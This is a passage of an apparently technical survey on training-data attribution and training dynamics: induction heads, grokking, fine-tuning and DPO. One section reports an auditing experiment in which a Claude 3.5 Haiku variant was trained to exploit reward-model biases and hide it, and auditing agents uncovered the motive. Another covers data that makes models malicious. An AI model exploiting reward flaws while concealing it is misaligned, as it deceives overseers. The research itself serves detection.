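All these scores share a basic difficulty that *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) describes. Nobody can directly observe how much a training example contributed, and knowing where it came from doesn't settle the question, because two examples from the same source can have very different effects. The study uses models that make predictions from tables of data, and trains them on tables that a program generates. Each table therefore comes with an exact record of how it was made, and the researchers can change the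 training data to test an attribution.

The equivalent for a large language model is to remove the high-scoring examples and train it again. Pre-training is far too expensive to repeat for this, but fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can be repeated many times.

### Using a model's internals to search its training data

Verbatim search and ordinary influence functions start from a particular piece of text, so they are less suited to studying a general tendency such as flattery, which can appear in many different sentences. Examining a model's internals can help researchers decide what to look for.

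One example is the case, mentioned earlier, of Opus 4.6 answering English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, each with a different unexpected language. In all five, the verbaliser's descriptions referred to that language well before the model began writing in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. The model therefore seemed to be guessing about the user from very little evidence. This led the researchers to the training examples in which the prompts had been translated but the replies had not. Those examples confirm that the error was in the data, though only a training run without them could show how much of the behaviour they caused.

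In a more controlled experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set AI agents to audit a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 preferences of reward models, including one for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an agent had to discover that Haiku was knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models.

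Agents with a verbaliser could do this without access to the training data. A typical agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations and found a reference to known biases of reward models. The choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from a verbaliser trained on a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for single preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

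Searching the data worked very well when agents looked in the right place. Agents that could search only the pre-training data often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the verbaliser did not improve their results. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from there and spent their time on it. The verbaliser improved these agents' results.

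Kowal and colleagues connect the two kinds of evidence mathematically. They use the influence formula but change the quantity $M$. Where an ordinary influence function measures the loss on a particular answer, theirs measures how strongly the model represents a concept,

$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and $v$ is a direction from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The resulting score, which they call Concept Influence, estimates how much a training example strengthens that concept in the model.

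The researchers tested the method on two models with seven and eight billion weights, using four fine-tuning data sets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice. Fine-tuning on such data can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They scored every example for its influence on a direction for "evil" or for flattery, removed the highest-scoring ones, fine-tuned again and had another language model rate the result. Removing these examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Fine-tuning on only the top 10 to 20% could make a model more evil than fine-tuning on everything. For insecure code, models fine-tuned on the full data set scored about 1 out of 100 for evil, and those fine-tuned on the selected examples scored roughly ten times as high.

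Concept Influence beat the ordinary influence function on all four data sets, and an example suggests why. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The ordinary influence function linked this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence linked it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, most of which came from the bad half of the data.

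Two shortcuts avoid gradients altogether. If $y$ is the answer in a training example and $y'$ is what the model would have written itself, one shortcut scores the example by

$$v \cdot \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right].$$

Subtracting the model's own answer makes sense because the model can't learn much from an example if it already answers that way. The second shortcut skips the subtraction and uses only $v \cdot a(x, y)$. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, excluding the time to approximate the inverse Hessian. The first shortcut took 142 seconds and the second took 57.

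The shortcuts did well when the fine-tuning data resembled the behaviour under test. They were much less reliable on wrong solutions to school maths problems, which have no obvious connection with evil, and the faster one sometimes failed entirely. But the fastest method did best on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations between people and assistants. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a base model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that the method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

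These experiments needed only a direction and a retraining run, not a circuit. Researchers are also beginning to link training data to specific mechanisms. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fits a simple formula that predicts from sparse-autoencoder features whether a model will refuse a request, then estimates how each fine-tuning example changed the formula. It separates the effect the examples have by changing how active the features are from the effect they have by changing the model's output probabilities. The accuracy of the attribution is limited by that of the formula, which is a simplified model of how refusal depends on the chosen features.

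## How mechanisms form and change during training

Training-data attribution doesn't show how training examples changed the model's internals, so researchers also compare checkpoints and alter training runs. Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI has to study training in this way, because an explanation of a training process can apply to any model it produces, while an explanation of a finished circuit may hold for only one set of weights.

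### How an induction head works

The best-studied example is the induction head. Suppose a model reads A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. To predict C, a head has to attend from the final B to the earlier C. A single head in a standard transformer can't do this, because in the first layer the key at C depends only on C, not on the B before it.

A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies B's identity to the position of C. The induction head's query at the final B then matches the key at C, so the head attends there and raises the score of C as the next token. The same weights work for any A, B and C, including combinations that never occurred in training.

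Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by what they do, because they could not trace the full mechanism in large models. They show the model a sequence of random tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score.

Two heads can meet this definition and work differently. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another method, in which an earlier head finds the first B and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Some induction heads in larger models do more than copy. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that should come next in the other language. Another handled lines such as "April fish", each followed by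 a number for its type. At "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same pattern of a month and an animal, rather than "grey bird", which shares a word.

### A sudden change early in training

These examples suggested to Olsson and colleagues that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better without any change to its weights. They measured this ability with a simple score, averaged over many texts:

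$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50},$$

where $L_{500}$ is the loss on the 500th token and $L_{50}$ the loss on the 50th. A model that benefits from the extra context has a negative score. A score of −0.4, for example, means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$.

The researchers calculated this score at checkpoints of 34 transformers. The benefit from context rose sharply from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then hardly changed. It ended up about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict every token better, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, so it cancels out in the score, which is the difference between two losses.

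Induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss curve also had a small bump there but flattened out steadily everywhere else. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump and little in-context learning.

The changes in individual predictions fit this explanation too. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before. We would expect this mistake from a model that had learned to copy, but not from one that had simply improved at English.

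None of this proves that the induction heads cause the improvement, because something else happening at the same time could cause both. Olsson and colleagues found no change in the training settings that could explain the window. But larger models have many more heads, and other useful pairs might form alongside the induction heads. The large models also had only about 15 checkpoints each, so the shape of their curves is less certain.

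### Changing when the mechanism can form

To test the causal claim, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In a "smeared key" model, each head mixes the key at a position with the key from the position before,

$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. If it is 0.6, the key at C is 60% the key for C and 40% the key for B. A query for B now matches at C without any help from a previous-token head, so one layer is enough.

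If induction heads produce the jump in in-context learning, smearing the keys should make the jump appear in one-layer models and come earlier in two-layer models, and both predictions were correct.

The smeared-key experiment changes whether and when induction heads can form, so it tests whether their formation brings in-context learning with it. Ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint. The model might have first learned to use context in another way and switched to induction heads later, and the ablation would give the same result. Olsson and colleagues also ablated heads in small models at checkpoints throughout training. In the models without MLPs, nearly all in-context learning depended on induction heads from the start of the jump onwards.

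The experiment is limited because smeared keys give every head direct access to the previous token, which might help mechanisms other than induction, and because the smeared-key models had only one or two layers. Olsson and colleagues say they have only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models with MLPs. They add that the mechanism behind in-context learning might change later in training while the score stays the same.

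### How gradual parts produce a sudden change

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested whether the sudden jump means that some part of the model appears suddenly. They used two-layer networks small enough to train many times. Each input sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the images again. After "A 0 B 1 A", for instance, the correct answer is 0. The labels are random in every sequence, so a network has to copy the answer from the context.

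For a long time, the network only learns to choose between the two labels it has just seen, and is right half the time. Then its loss falls sharply, induction heads form, and accuracy reaches 99.99%.

Singh's team investigated the jump by clamping activations throughout training, so that part of the mechanism was in place from the first step and the network had to learn only the rest. When they supplied the complete previous-token step, the jump still occurred, but it took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except the copying of the label, the loss fell smoothly, without a jump. They concluded that the network has to learn to carry the previous token's identity forward, match the query with the right key, and copy the label to the output. It learns each of these three fairly smoothly if the other two are already in place.

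The jump occurs because each part is of little use without the others. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which the output is a product of three learned quantities. In its simplest form, these are single numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, the target is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Training then raises $a$ at a rate proportional to

$$(1-abc)\,bc.$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01, because improving $a$ hardly helps while $b$ and $c$ are near zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, the numbers take about 810 steps to reach 0.5, where their product is still only 0.125. Reaching 0.9 takes only 140 more steps and raises the product to 0.73. If $b$ and $c$ are fixed at 1 from the start, the rate is $1-a$ and there is no plateau.

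The induction heads were largely interchangeable. The network reached 98% accuracy with only its strongest second-layer head switched on, and did about as well with only that head switched off. Removing any of the weaker heads made almost no difference. This redundancy arose without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause of similar redundancy in GPT-2 Small. A network with only one second-layer head still learned the task, though more slowly, so the extra heads may persist because they speed up learning.

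Clamping also showed why the jump comes later on some data. Adding more kinds of character made only matching harder to learn, and adding more labels made only copying harder. The loss curve for the whole network looks much the same in both cases. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models in the same way, but they did not train any language models to check.

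### Abilities that fade and heads that take over

Further training can remove an ability that a model has already learned. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks on sequences of labelled characters in which each character kept the same label throughout training. A network could predict a character's label by copying it from an earlier example of that character in the sequence or by memorising it in its weights.

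Both methods give the right answer on the training data, so the researchers needed separate tests to distinguish them. In one, they reassigned the labels at random, so only copying from the context would work. In the other, they left the character out of the context, so only memory would work.

Earlier researchers had stopped training similar networks after 500,000 steps, when the networks were still copying from the context. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps and found that the ability to copy peaked and then faded, as the network slowly came to rely on what it had memorized. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the change.

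Copying and memory seem to compete for space in the network. Copying faded more slowly in networks with a wider residual stream, even though the extra width did not consistently help networks that could only copy. Earlier work had found that transformers store facts in their MLPs. Applying weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, to the MLPs also made copying last longer, but applying it only to the attention layers did not. To explain why memory eventually replaces copying, Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never puts all its weight on the right example, so copying always leaves a small error, though they had not tested this.

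With moderate weight decay across the whole network, the copying ability did not fade within the training time tested, but the network memorised little or nothing. Having more kinds of character delayed the fading, as did making some kinds much more common than others. Ordinary language has a huge number of words, most of them rare, which may be why nobody had reported the fading in large language models. The 2023 experiments did not include large language models.

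A language model can also keep an ability but use different heads for it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt. After "hot cold tall short fast", for example, the model should write "slow". A head that copies literally can't produce "slow", because the word isn't in the prompt. Function vector heads can help because they carry information about the task, in this case giving the opposite. According to Barez and colleagues' summary of the results, some induction heads turn into function vector heads during training, and the function vector heads come to dominate few-shot learning.

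The checkpoints show that induction heads may be an earlier stage of the heads that perform few-shot learning in the finished model. Someone who examined only the finished model might miss this connection and conclude that induction heads have little to do with few-shot learning. The finding also qualifies the original claim about in-context learning, because Olsson's score measures how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones and could stay constant while the heads responsible for a particular task change.

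### Grokking

Grokking is the reverse of what happened in the fading experiments, where networks moved from a general method to memorisation. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, learns a rule that also works on new ones. Power and colleagues described this in 2022, using small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition.

Addition modulo 7 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, so 5 + 4 gives 2. Researchers train a network on some of the possible pairs and test it on the rest. The network soon gets every training pair right but stays near chance on the others. Much later, with no change in the training procedure, its accuracy on the test pairs rises sharply.

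In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what such networks learn. According to Barez and colleagues, the finished network adds numbers using trigonometric identities. This amounts to placing the seven numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock, and adding their angles. The number 5 is five sevenths of a turn and 4 is four sevenths. Together they make nine sevenths, which ends at the same place as two sevenths, and 2 is the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

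The network also has to turn the angle into a score for each possible answer $c$. With two frequencies, the score is

$$s(c) = \cos\frac{2\pi(5+4-c)}{7} + \cos\frac{4\pi(5+4-c)}{7}.$$

Both cosines equal 1 only when $5+4-c$ is a multiple of 7.

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
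| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The correct answer, 2, scores 2.0, and the next-highest answers, 1 and 3, score about 0.40. With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer would lead by only 0.38, so adding the second frequency makes the lead about four times as large.

The network doesn't need to know the sum before it can calculate these cosines. The identity

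$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

gives the cosine of the combined angle from the sines and cosines of the two separate angles. A similar identity gives the sine, and the network can then compare the result with the angle for each answer.

### Progress measures

Once researchers know what the finished mechanism looks like, they can go back through the checkpoints and measure how much of it had formed at each one. Barez and colleagues call such a quantity a progress measure, a single number calculated from the model's internals that changes continuously as a mechanism forms. For modular addition, a researcher could keep only the part of the output that follows the right cosines and measure how well it predicts the answer. Removing that part instead would show how much the network still relies on memorization.

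Nanda's measures showed that the general mechanism grew gradually during the long plateau in test accuracy. Accuracy jumped when this mechanism became dominant and training removed the parts that had memorised the examples.

Accuracy can jump even when a mechanism grows gradually. Suppose leftover memorisation adds 1 to the score of the wrong answer 3, and the cosine mechanism has reached a fraction $s$ of its full strength. The right answer's score minus the score of 3 is then $1.6s - 1$. This difference rises steadily with $s$, but the network keeps giving the wrong answer until $s$ passes about 0.63.

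Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) similarly argued that language models' abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the answers. If an answer has five tokens and the model gets each right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, $p^5$ rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A benchmark that accepts only fully correct answers therefore makes the improvement look more abrupt than it is.

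This explains some reported jumps but not all. Barez and colleagues cite several studies that found sharp changes in continuous measures and in the loss on individual examples. A smooth average can also hide sharp changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) grouped examples by how their losses changed during training, and found that the model learned some groups abruptly while the overall loss showed nothing unusual.

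### Why a network stops memorising

Progress measures show when the general mechanism grows, but not why training favours it over memorisation that already works. Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation based on weight decay. Both mechanisms get the training examples right, but one may need larger weights to produce the same scores. Weight decay pushes the network towards the mechanism that needs smaller weights, which Varma's team called more efficient.

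Memorisation becomes less efficient with more training data, because each new example takes up more of the network's weights, while a general rule uses the same amount however many examples there are. For example, if memorising used one unit of weight per example and the rule used 500 units in total, the rule would be more efficient only with more than 500 examples.

This account predicts two effects. A network that has learned the rule and then continues training on fewer than 500 examples should go back to memorising and do badly on new cases, which Varma's team called ungrokking. With close to 500 examples, neither mechanism has a clear advantage, so the network should generalise late and only partly, which they called semi-grokking. Barez and colleagues report that experiments confirmed both predictions.

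A theory that correctly predicts new effects is much more convincing than one designed to fit the known grokking curve. The explanation may fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition because it relies on "efficiency", but it still predicted what the networks would do on different data.

Weight decay may also connect grokking to the fading experiments. In those experiments, weight decay kept the copying ability from fading, so Singh and colleagues infer that copying from the context needs smaller weights than memorising.

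Grokking is a poor guide to how long such changes would take in a language model. Grokking experiments usually repeat a small data set many times, while developers train language models on enormous data sets with little repetition. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has shown that the numerical results carry over to large-scale pre-training.

### Persistence across checkpoints, sizes and seeds

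If mechanisms can change this much during training, a circuit found at one checkpoint may not be present at the next. Tigges and colleagues (2024) looked for the same circuits in language models of several sizes, at many checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues describe the result as mixed. The overall algorithm stays the same, but the particular components that carry it out change considerably.

How long a claim about a model stays true during training can depend on how detailed it is. The claim that the model finds the repeated name and avoids it may hold for many checkpoints, while the claim that head 9 in layer 9 copies the name may hold for only a few. Biderman and colleagues argue that statements about individual neurons are usually too detailed to describe anything stable, and that a scientific theory should describe what stays constant. Monitoring needs more detail, and a developer who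 monitors a particular head has to check that it still performs the same function after further training.

The timing of learning seems fairly reproducible across training runs. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) found that language models trained with different random seeds mostly gained abilities at similar stages and developed similar representations, although a few runs were very different. Chang and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on a million individual tokens through five pre-training runs and found that, for some tokens, it rose or fell suddenly at consistent points in every run.

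The location of a mechanism can vary between training runs. Rivière and Trott (2025) studied the attention heads that help a model decide which meaning of an ambiguous word applies, and found that the layers containing the most important heads varied with the random seed. Li and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and found that their attention patterns were related to how they behaved on unfamiliar inputs. In such cases, even the general method a model uses can vary, and models that agree on ordinary inputs may disagree on unusual ones.

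Features are harder to follow through training than attention heads. A head keeps its place in the network, but a feature is a direction in activation space, and the direction that represents French at one checkpoint may represent something else at another. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint therefore works less well on others. One solution is to train a single dictionary on activations from several checkpoints, so that each feature has the same entry throughout.

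Ge and colleagues (2026), among others, have tracked features through pre-training. Barez and colleagues report a broadly consistent order across such studies. Features for particular tokens and other surface patterns form first, followed by more abstract ones, including some that respond to the same meaning in several languages. A feature usually starts out noisy and becomes clearer. Its direction keeps drifting for some time after its meaning has settled, then stabilises.

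These results are a reason to repeat an experiment at neighbouring checkpoints and with other seeds before describing a mechanism as typical of a model. This takes much less compute for small models than for large ones, and many developers do not release their checkpoints.

### Altering what forms

A mechanism that persists in every run might still be a by-product that the model doesn't need. For example, some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of object, which made them seem promising for interpretability. Leavitt and Morcos (2021) found that such neurons harm performance. Biderman and colleagues report that Ranadive and colleagues (2023) later showed that these neurons are left over from an early stage of training.

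Researchers can test whether a mechanism contributes to an ability by interfering with the mechanism's formation, as in the smeared-key experiment. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with syntactic attention in masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words in a sentence. Some heads in these models learn to attend along grammatical relations, such as from a verb to its subject.

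This attention structure appeared suddenly, during a sharp fall in the loss, and the models' scores on a grammar benchmark improved afterwards. Because this order alone doesn't prove that the structure caused the improvement, Chen's team changed when the structure formed by adding a term to the training loss that discouraged it. According to Barez and colleagues, suppressing the structure delayed the models' grammatical ability.

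This is good evidence that the models normally rely on the structure to learn grammar. Adding a term to the loss is less precise than clamping, however, because it can also change other parts of the network. Singh and colleagues designed clamping, which sets the activations directly, partly to avoid this problem. But clamping requires researchers to know what the finished activations should look like, which is much easier for an induction head in a two-layer network than for grammar.

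In a forked run, researchers continue training from a saved checkpoint several times, with one difference between the copies. Frankle and colleagues (2020) varied the random noise in training, such as the order of the examples. Copies that split off early could end up at quite different solutions, while later ones tended to reach solutions where the loss stayed low all along the straight line between their weights. The outcome therefore seems to be largely settled partway through training, which suggests that attempts to change it should start early.

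The order in which a model sees its training data can also affect what it learns. Achille and colleagues (2019) found that poor data early in training can cause permanent weaknesses, while the same data later does not. When Bruijns and colleagues (2026) trained models on one task before another, the models learned separable circuits for the two tasks, which made it easier to train a model to refuse one task without affecting the other.

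Gradient routing controls more directly where a mechanism forms. Cloud and colleagues (2024) allowed examples of a chosen concept to update only certain weights, so that the model had to learn the concept in that part of the network. A developer could then switch that part off. Developers don't have to search for the mechanism after training, but they do have to decide in advance which concepts to separate and identify the examples that teach them.

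Developers can also try to keep an ability from forming by removing the data that would teach it. O'Brien and colleagues (2026) filtered text related to biological hazards out of the pre-training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models did not learn the targeted knowledge, which was hard to restore even by fine-tuning. This experiment shows that the data mattered for the ability, but it doesn't identify the mechanism that would have formed. Developers don't need to know the mechanism to prevent the ability.

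### Forecasting from checkpoints

Interventions during training are most useful if developers know what a model is about to learn. Scaling laws already let them predict its overall loss from smaller models, but a smooth overall loss is a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear.

Snell and colleagues (2024) predicted whether abilities would appear in language models by fine-tuning small models on the task of interest. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and the size of this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. By fitting this relationship, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. The method uses only the models' behaviour, so it is a baseline that forecasts based on a model's internals should beat.

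Biderman and colleagues describe an earlier project, from 2023, that tried to predict which passages a large model would memorise without training it all the way through. The project prioritised catching as many memorised passages as possible, because missing one is much worse than raising a false alarm. If the forecast misses a passage, the developer may spend a lot of money on a model that leaks private data, whereas a false alarm only means abandoning a cheap trial run.

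Partly trained checkpoints of the large model gave better forecasts of memorisation than fully trained smaller models, but the forecasts were still not good enough, and the problem remains open. One difficulty is that memorisation changes during training. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that models memorise passages most readily around 10 to 20% of the way through training. Other work suggests that models gradually forget early passages unless those passages reappear, so a passage memorised at one checkpoint may be lost by the end.

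Internal measurements might give earlier warning of new abilities than behaviour does. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the models got much better at factual questions. In Chen's experiments, the attention structure came before the improvement in grammar. If a dangerous ability emerged the same way, a developer who tracked its mechanism could stop training before the ability appeared.

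Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective, because researchers usually need the finished mechanism to know what to look for. Nanda's team could measure the growth of the cosine mechanism only after working out how the trained network added numbers, so nobody could have used that measure to anticipate the mechanism in the first network that learned it. Studies that use the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a model's solution is, have also so far mostly matched its changes to events the researchers already knew about.

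Hindsight also makes a warning sign look more reliable than it is. Suppose a researcher tracks 200 internal quantities, and each has a 5% chance of changing noticeably for unrelated reasons just before an ability appears. About ten will look like warning signs. A study of one finished run can't measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often the same quantities change when no new ability follows.

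A fair test would fix the measure, the threshold and the predicted ability before a new run begins, and include runs in which the ability never appears. Researchers could develop the measure on a small model and apply it to a larger one. The seed results are encouraging because they suggest that abilities usually appear at similar stages. But if the mechanism moves to different heads, as Tigges and colleagues found, a measure tied to particular heads could miss it. Barez and colleagues describe such forecasts as underdeveloped for abilities that matter to safety. They also say nobody has yet published a complete system at scale that monitors a training run, intervenes when a measurement leaves its agreed range, and then checks that the intervention worked.

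## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Fine-tuning is the easiest part of training to study because researchers often have the fine-tuning data and the model from before and after. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach an assistant to refuse dangerous requests.

Suppose fine-tuning makes a model better at remembering which object is in which box. The model may have built a new circuit for this. It may have had a circuit already and made it more accurate. Or the circuit may have worked well all along, and the model now uses it on prompts where it used to do something else. These explanations predict different results when researchers intervene:

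| What fine-tuning did | What the original model contains | What an intervention should show |
|---|---|---|
| Built a new mechanism | Nothing that does the job | Deleting the new parts removes the ability |
| Strengthened an old mechanism | The same parts, working less well | Copying those parts' activations into the original model improves it |
| Changed when the model uses a mechanism | The whole mechanism, in working order | A small change brings the old behaviour back |

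One training run can do all of these to different abilities.

### Small additions to old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning in small transformers whose abilities they could control. They trained the models on tasks involving strings of letters, including counting how often a given letter occurs. Then they fine-tuned the models to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, they planted a shortcut by giving every string exactly one more b than it had a's, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

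Models whose pre-training rarely included counting b's learned the shortcut and did well only on strings where the rule held. They also seemed to lose the ability to count a's, but a linear probe could still read the number of a's from their activations. When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the models got better at counting a's again and worse at the new task. Fine-tuning had apparently left the old ability in place and added a small step after it. If $f(x)$ is the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$, which they call a wrapper, can be as simple as "add one".

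They also retrained the models on the original task to see how quickly the ability came back. Models whose pre-training had included plenty of b-counting could count a's well again within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had relied on the shortcut took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b's but never a's in pre-training took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is fairly small, so deleting neurons gives better evidence for wrappers than the retraining times do.

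The result also depends on gentle fine-tuning. The researchers built some transformers by hand, so they knew exactly which letter each attention head should attend to. With a low learning rate, the heads kept attending to the old letter after fine-tuning. With a higher rate and no shortcut in the data, the attention pattern changed. Models therefore seem to learn wrappers when a small correction to an old ability is enough.

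### A circuit that works better

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's 2023 language model Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Random guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

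They used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original model. Some heads detect the right object's position in the list, others pass that position to the end of the prompt, and a last group uses it to look up the object and copy its name. They then tested the same heads in the fine-tuned models, with every other head mean-ablated.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads |
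|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing further | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small matrices added to the weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all the weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads got almost nothing right. In the models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the old circuit alone did better than the whole original Llama, so fine-tuning must have improved it. This is surprising because the arithmetic problems contained no boxes.

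To find which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran the original and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the original, a method they call cross-model activation patching. Copying only the outputs of the look-up heads raised the original model, Llama-7B, to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass the position along also raised accuracy considerably. The method could have failed completely if the two models had come to use different directions for the same information.

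When the researchers searched for the circuit again in the arithmetic models, however, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so fine-tuning strengthened the existing algorithm while adding about a hundred components to the circuit. Tigges and colleagues found the same pattern in pre-training, where the algorithm stayed the same while its components changed.

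The experiment covered one task in one family of models. Llama-7B was already fairly good at the task, so the experiment can't show what fine-tuning does when the original model has no circuit to improve. The researchers also counted every MLP as part of the circuit without examining what the MLPs do, so any change in them would be hard to see.

### Preference training and toxic text

Developers also fine-tune models to stop doing things. One popular method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt and trains the model to favour one over the other. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. For a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, the loss is

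$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is a setting. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the rejected text, the loss falls to 0.63.

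Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. They made 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, though about 6,000 were enough to train the model. On 1,199 prompts that tend to produce abusive text, the model's average score from an automatic toxicity detector fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

To see how, they broke each MLP into its neurons:

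$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x).$$

Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how active it is on the input $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity $m_i$. The function $\phi$ is the MLP's nonlinearity. The researchers trained a probe for toxic text and looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of these vectors raised the scores of swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the activations lowered the toxicity score to 0.305, so the direction affected the output.

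These value vectors were almost unchanged after DPO. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. But the toxic neurons had become less active. According to Lee and colleagues, many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in the residual stream, away from the region where those neurons respond. The model still had the ability to write toxic text but had learned to bypass it. To check this, the researchers made a small edit to the weights so that a few toxic neurons would respond more easily, and toxicity rose to 0.458. For the conference version, they also studied Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights.

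Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, later found that this account was incomplete. Andrew Lee, who had led the first study, was one of them. They took the original model and set the activity of its 256 most toxic neurons to the average values from after DPO, leaving everything else alone. If quieter toxic neurons explained the improvement, this should have reproduced most of it. In GPT-2 Medium, toxicity fell only from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO itself brought it down to 0.210. (They used a different detector, so their scores don't match the earlier ones.) The toxic neurons therefore explained

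$$\frac{0.545-0.465}{0.545-0.210} \approx 24\%$$

of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, they explained about 2.5%.

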